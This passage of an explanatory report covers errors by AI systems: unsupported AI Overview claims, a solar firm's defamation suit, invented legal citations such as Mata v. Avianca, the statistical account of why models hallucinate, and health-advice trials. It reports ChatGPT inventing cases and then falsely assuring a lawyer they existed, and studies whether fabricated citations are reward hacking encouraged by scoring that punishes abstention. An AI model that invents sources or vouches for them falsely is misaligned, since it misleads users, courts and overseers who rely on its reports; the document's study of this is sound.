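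The 11% is probably too high for other reasons too. Xu and colleagues did not read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers copied them, so correct forecasts counted as unsupported. The searches were also unusual, since about half concerned sport.

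An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi, an AI company, tested overviews on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links. Oumi counted an overview as unsupported if even one claim lacked support. This standard explains most of the apparent conflict with Xu and colleagues, since only 41.9% of the overviews they studied would meet it. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even as accuracy improved. TechSpot reports that Google called Oumi's test flawed because the questions did not resemble real searches.

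A claim that its source supports can also be false. An overview that accurately repeated Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking would have passed Xu and colleagues' check, which can catch misreadings and confabulations but not outdated pages, satire or planted lies. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of how many claims in the overviews are false.

Newer chatbots still repeat false claims from the web. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. It reported in late August that multiple models gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims. News coverage of the bixonimania hoax seems to have corrected several chatbots, but in Full Fact's tests a published fact check was not always enough to do so.

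### Who checks the answer

AI summaries make people less likely to visit other websites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with their searches. The experiment is stronger evidence than surveys of self-reported habits, though it does not show how often people open the links inside a summary.

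People who visit fewer websites don't necessarily make worse decisions. In an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), people who searched with ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, but did just as well at picking the best option. Skipping the sources does harm mainly when the answer is wrong, and users usually can't tell when it is.

Many of the EBU's journalists suspected that citations make a wrong answer more convincing. Yle's team used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that give an impression of research without supporting the text. For example, Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. The others included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The journalists' suspicion is reasonable, but they were grading answers.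 To test it, researchers would have to show readers the same false answer with and without links.

In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Broadcasters may also lose trust over errors they did not make, as 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained mistakes.

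Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied who checks a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and the researchers made it wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot's tone was warm for some participants and neutral for others.

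People still accepted wrong answers when they could check them. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing opinion of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. If people outside the experiment behave the same way, adding more links will do little for those who most need them.

Users of the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than users of the neutral chatbot did. Yazan and colleagues think the warm style probably left people less certain, and they describe its influence as indirect. A company can change a chatbot's tone with a line in the system prompt, so it could increase belief in false answers without changing their content.

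People who consulted a second AI source tended to score higher, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and the people who thought to ask another chatbot may already have been better at such tasks. Two chatbots can also find the same bad page. The experiment was artificial, too. Participants earned ten pence per question, so they had little reason to check carefully, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, which few real ones are. One of the "correct" answers is now out of date, because Guyana has since overtaken Suriname as the country with the most forest per person.

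### Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Isanti, Minnesota, says it lost customers because of a wrong answer. No court has yet tested the allegations in its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025).

According to the complaint, Wolf River employees discovered in September 2024 that Google was telling people the firm was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. Google cited four pages: a Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar deals, a customer review, a notice from the attorney general, and a KROC News report about a real lawsuit in 2022. Wolf River states that none of them mentions a lawsuit against it, and that the last two don't mention the firm.

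The complaint does not state that either the Star Tribune article or the review omits the firm. A likely explanation is that the system merged pages about Wolf River with pages about a lawsuit against other solar companies. That would make the summary a retrieval error caused by drawing on several pages.

Wolf River also alleges that Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the firm's name. If that is right, Google prompted people to ask the question that it answered falsely, whereas hardly anyone had a reason to ask about bixonimania.

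PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the attorney general. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even though the chief executive had assured them the statements were false. If this is accurate, the customer checked the answer with the firm itself, which had an obvious reason to deny it.

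A customer's stated reason for cancelling is better evidence of harm than a survey about trust, but here the reason is reported by Wolf River in its own lawsuit. Some customers may have left because of genuine complaints or the Star Tribune's reporting. Testimony from the customers and a comparison of cancellation rates before and after the summary appeared would help. The firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

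In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). The decision did not address whether the summary was defamatory or caused Wolf River to lose any contracts, and no ruling on either question seems to have followed.

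A German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, though the ruling is preliminary, according to Belanger (2026) in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies.

Google has offered a different defence in an Illinois case, arguing that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, because disclaimers accompany them (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The BBC's survey suggests that many people do trust such summaries, at least in Britain, and in Wolf River's account of the $150,000 contract, a customer believed one over the firm's own chief executive.

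## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

Confabulation is usually hard to prove. When Perplexity quoted BBC articles, the BBC could report only that it had failed to find two of the quotations. Confabulation is easier to prove in court filings because a legal citation gives the volume and page of a published decision, and anyone can look there to see whether the decision exists. If it doesn't, the judge often questions the lawyer and records what happened.

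### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because Mata had filed it after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and he needed earlier decisions to support this. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He thought it was a kind of "super search engine", although ChatGPT did not search anything at the time.

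Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* records Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it produced a general argument that cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases". He worded these requests as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT answered with invented decisions.

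The invented opinions looked real only at a glance. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" had a docket number, a page reference and the names of three real judges, but the docket number and page belonged to other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The text began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cited itself as a precedent. In at least one instance, ChatGPT took the name of a real Supreme Court decision, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, and gave it a different court, year and subject. The training text would have contained many judicial opinions, so the model had learned their format well, but it had no real ruling on this legal point to repeat.

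Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had already looked for Varghese without success. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access and "never thought it could be made up." He put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the affidavit that presented them to the court.

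Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. ChatGPT could not search either one, so this was a second confabulation in support of the first. It is unclear how much the answer misled Schwartz. He first presented it as an assurance he had relied on, but later said it had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

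In June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that the court also dismissed Mata's claim. Castel's order shows that he imposed the penalty largely for what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned the citations. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the mistake in March or April.

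### The Charlotin database

Mata became the famous case, but Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists earlier decisions from Brazil, Western Australia and Maine. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether the problem was real. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

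Entries in Charlotin's database are court decisions that discuss the use of AI and find or imply that someone relied on invented material. The database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Some entries record only a warning. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and it cannot provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings are written with AI.

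Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts name ChatGPT more often than any other tool, but the database does not identify the tool in about four in five of the lawyers' cases.

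The number of new cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording, though. The November figures include about 1,600 cases from before mid-May 2026, but the database listed only 1,455 on 17 May, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow.

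In February, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* that AI errors in court filings now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to spot than a case that does not exist. The court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

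In June, the Ninth Circuit went further in Lnu v. Blanche, fining the lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before the court for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that they had used AI, and the court wrote that an honest motion might have led to a lighter penalty.

In a 2026 English case, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. She may therefore never have chosen to consult a chatbot. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

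### Why a model invents a case

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives the best-known explanation, which is statistical. The team, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues divide training into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which its developers train it further to give useful answers. They argue that pretraining produces confabulation even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove it because of how the industry scores models.

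The first argument concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell by reading a lot of English, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it has to have read that birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of birthdays the model has never read. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. With so many species seen only once, there must be others not yet seen, and Turing's method gives a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to one of them.

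If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember those facts perfectly well, but their share indicates how many other birthdays it never saw. The proof of this bound assumes that the facts are random and that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it gives statements the same probabilities as the training text does. The bound also includes small correction terms, some of which shrink as the training text grows.

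Models probably get court decisions wrong for the same reason they get birthdays wrong. Many appear rarely, if at all, in their training data. A landmark Supreme Court case will appear thousands of times, but an ordinary appeal about a missed flight may appear once or never. In Mata, Avianca argued that no decision supported Schwartz's theory. If that was right, no amount of training data would have helped the model find a real case that did.

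Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The model can act as the judge in this test if we count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|. Then

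share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The judge can go wrong by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting true statements. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts 10% of all the falsehoods, they make up at least 10% of the model's output. Suppose instead that the judge rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold must then also make up 10% of its output. Nearly all of that 10% must be false, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The formula doubles the misjudged share because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

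Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.3% if we leave out answers such as "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least 19.7% of the statements it writes will therefore be false. Writing a birthday is harder than judging one because the model has to avoid all 364 wrong dates.

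A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but the theorem doesn't rule it out because it would be badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, can therefore say that hallucinations are not inevitable. A model can abstain, and post-training could teach it when to do so.

### Tests that give no credit for abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame the failure of post-training on benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When that answer earns nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score. Developers who pick the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

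*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

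Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it will gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 60% sure should abstain at this threshold, though it should guess on a more lenient test:

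| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score from answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

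They also tested a safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a company trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models scored better with the safeguard, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was zero, they used the second answer to choose the better guess instead of abstaining.

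Later models still guess a lot. The blog Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Among the questions a model did not get right, the rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all questions right, so it was wrong on about 37%. With 3 points deducted per error, its score would have been far below zero. The large gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. Newer models have since replaced all three.

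### Objections to the statistical account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because tests reward them for it. It argues that a model only computes the next piece of text and never chooses between answering and staying silent, so rewards can change the style of its answers but cannot stop it from generating them. The description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and training can make it more likely. The five models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested without search gave that kind of answer to many of the news questions.

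*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the theory's first version, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. In that version, a "fact" is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it explains confabulation better than it explains retrieval errors.

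The weakest part of the account is the link between how tests are scored and how models behave. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on most benchmarks, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer to testing this link. He put 900 questions, a third of them about US federal case law, to twelve open models at various stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after.

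Asking for citations also made the post-trained models fabricate far more, but not the original models that had only been through pretraining. The difference between the two groups was 48 percentage points. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 13 to 28 points more than asking for longer answers did, depending on the version of the analysis, so length alone does not explain the increase. This fits the prompts in Mata, where ChatGPT cited nothing when Schwartz asked for an argument and started inventing cases when he asked for them.

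However, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and that did not happen. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply citations they did not have. Naboulsi concludes that whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". The models were fairly small, and only one person checked the labels by hand, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to the best chatbots.

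### What search and legal databases repair

A model that can retrieve real decisions relies less on guessing, which Charlotin's figures may partly reflect, but its answers can still be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and nobody seems to have published a newer rate. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled in Farris on a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, a product from the company behind Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

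Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

Checking the finished document works better for invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. It would have caught Varghese in seconds. But it cannot determine whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read the case. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a decision requires another tool, usually one with a paid subscription. Hicks also cites a test of AI-written briefs in which briefs from even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that the client did not need to give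 up.

Invented cases can also get into the records that these tools search. Castel attached the full text of the fake Varghese opinion to his order as an appendix. If a search tool returned the appendix without the order, the user would see what looks like a judgment, and a chatbot that repeated it would be making a retrieval error. People can also repeat fake cases by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm at the sanctions stage listed three of them among the authorities in their own brief, though they soon corrected it.

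### Why the lawyers did not check

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, and looking up a citation takes a minute or two. Schwartz went wrong in Mata partly because he mistook ChatGPT for a search engine, which would have meant that a case he could not find elsewhere was only obscure. The fake opinions also had what he called "indicia of reliability", such as captions, detailed facts and judges from the correct locations. Such details normally suggest that an opinion is real because a person would have to go to some trouble to forge them, but a language model produces them as easily as any other text.

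LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, and he read the brief for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He was supposed to be a safeguard, but he trusted Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT. In a similar Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

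After three years of headlines about fake citations, ignorance of the risk is a weaker explanation for these filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what he had written about the cases. More training would probably not have helped, because he already knew about the risk. He still needed to read the decisions, which he had used AI to avoid doing.

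*You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases from Charlotin's database and found that judges often said lawyers could reduce the penalty by admitting they had used AI. Many lawyers made excuses anyway. Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, found the fake cases before his hearing, did not tell the court and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on probation.

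### What the false citations cost

Most fines are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Some of these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The largest figure was $110,204, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the claims they were meant to support, and it called this a cover-up.

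The size of the fine has little to do with the number of fake citations. Schwartz and LoDuca admitted to citing six invented decisions, so their $5,000 penalty comes to about $830 each. In LeTennier, a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer received a $5,000 sanction for 23 fake citations, or about $220 each. He had argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the court.

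False citations take up the time of opposing lawyers and judges. In Mata, Avianca's lawyers searched for cases that did not exist, and Judge Castel repeated the search, issued several orders and held a hearing. Courts sometimes make the offender pay for this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already ended the case as a punishment, so the client may have lost a claim because of the lawyer's mistake. Mata's claim might well have failed even without the false citations.

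None of these costs arose because a judge believed a false citation. The other party has a strong motive to check citations, which gives courts a protection that a lone chatbot user lacks. But the database can include only the fakes that somebody caught. In Elizondo v. City of Laredo, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court asked lawyers to check each other's citations more carefully, because errors might otherwise go unnoticed and lead to "an outcome unsupported by law".

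### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers have no opposing lawyer to check what a chatbot tells them. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days, so he bought tickets. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

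Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

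Nobody established how the error arose. The chatbot may have repeated an outdated page, which would be a retrieval error, or it may have confabulated the 90-day rule. It may not have used a language model, since many customer-service chatbots in 2022 gave answers that employees had written in advance. There was no sign that Air Canada meant to mislead anyone, but it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

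The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read that page. A court would have expected a lawyer to do so, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

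## Health advice and what people do with it

Jake Moffatt had receipts to prove that he acted on a chatbot's false answer. Most users leave no such record, so the best evidence on what people do with an answer comes from experiments, many of them about health.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name every condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

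The team, based at the Oxford Internet Institute, randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

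Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies a success rate of no more than 48%.

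Compared with a search engine, the chatbots therefore didn't improve people's choice of care or make it measurably worse. In all four groups, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information got lost

Some participants did not give the model all the relevant information. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, though in seven of these the user added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

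*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots direct patients to care, illustrates how much can depend on one more detail, which a doctor would have asked about. The same first message might call for an ambulance if the user then mentions weakness on one side of the body, or for rest and a snack if they mention a skipped meal.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants wrote one down in at most about a third, so roughly half of those who received a correct suggestion did not use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' lists. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the lists, which is hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

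The models also gave some plainly bad answers. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two people given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. Even without that detail, the first person's symptoms were alarming enough to make lying down dangerous advice.

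Other participants recovered from errors. In one case, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients to see whether companies could find such problems without recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to people's performance. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

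The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which search engines and the NHS website work well, so chatbots might compare better on rare ones. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

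### Newer models

The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now very old. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial on the public with models from 2026. The closest match is an experiment with doctors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). Doctors who could consult GPT-5.4 improved only modestly and still did worse than leading models working alone. Those who used it averaged fewer than two exchanges with it, and they left many good recommendations in their transcripts out of their own plans. If they had adopted every recommendation, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. So correct suggestions still go unused even when the model is much better and the reader has medical training.

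A chatbot that asks more questions might get better information from its users. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five ways of discussing their symptoms with a model in the Fitbit app, some of which prompted the model to ask follow-up questions. But the study assessed the accuracy of the model's diagnoses, and the Oxford trial shows that an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a good decision.

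*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's health answers did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded its models. For the study, 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories up to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health. The researchers judged each response twice, once by itself and once in light of what the model could have known about the user, because the same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another.

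*CARE-Bench* also cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The test made the model choose from lettered options and did not let it ask questions, so the rates may differ in ordinary conversations.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

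People can use a chatbot's correct suggestions well only if they can recognise them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answered the same questions, and four doctors rated its answers. Based on those ratings, 56% of the answers fell into a "high accuracy" group and 44% into a "low accuracy" group.

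In the first of three experiments, about 100 people tried to guess whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as if they had tossed a coin, but felt fairly confident. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them or how accurate they were. They judged whether each answer was valid and used a scale from 1 to 5 for the other questions, imagining that they were the patient:

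| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trust | Would follow it | Would seek medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.42 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.66 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The differences in the last two columns could easily be due to chance. Only the accurate AI answers scored reliably higher than the doctors' on validity and trust.

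The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is harder to support. The doctors had typed quick replies on a forum, including one that ended with "zero basis to believe healthy". Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered their trust in them. The accuracy ratings are also doubtful. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other doctors to rate the answers without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and those of the HealthTap doctors. Doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been about as good as the human ones.

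Shekar and colleagues also count it as harmful that people wanted to see a doctor after an inaccurate answer. Some of those visits would be unnecessary, but in others the patient would discover the mistake.

In the third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the label credited a doctor than when it credited AI, but the label had no such effect on inaccurate answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews other experiments, in which people had weaker intentions to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of this evidence concerns intentions, and few studies observe what people actually do.

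Surveys measure behaviour a little more directly. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, so these people may have ignored much of what they read without checking it.

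### Bad decisions after true answers

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how community health workers in India responded to correct and incorrect chatbot advice in fairly clear-cut cases. The workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. With one version of the chatbot, Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones.

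These figures can be used to work out how much a chatbot's error rate matters. If following a false answer and rejecting a true one both count as bad decisions, then

P(bad decision) = P(false answer) × P(follows it) + P(true answer) × P(rejects it).

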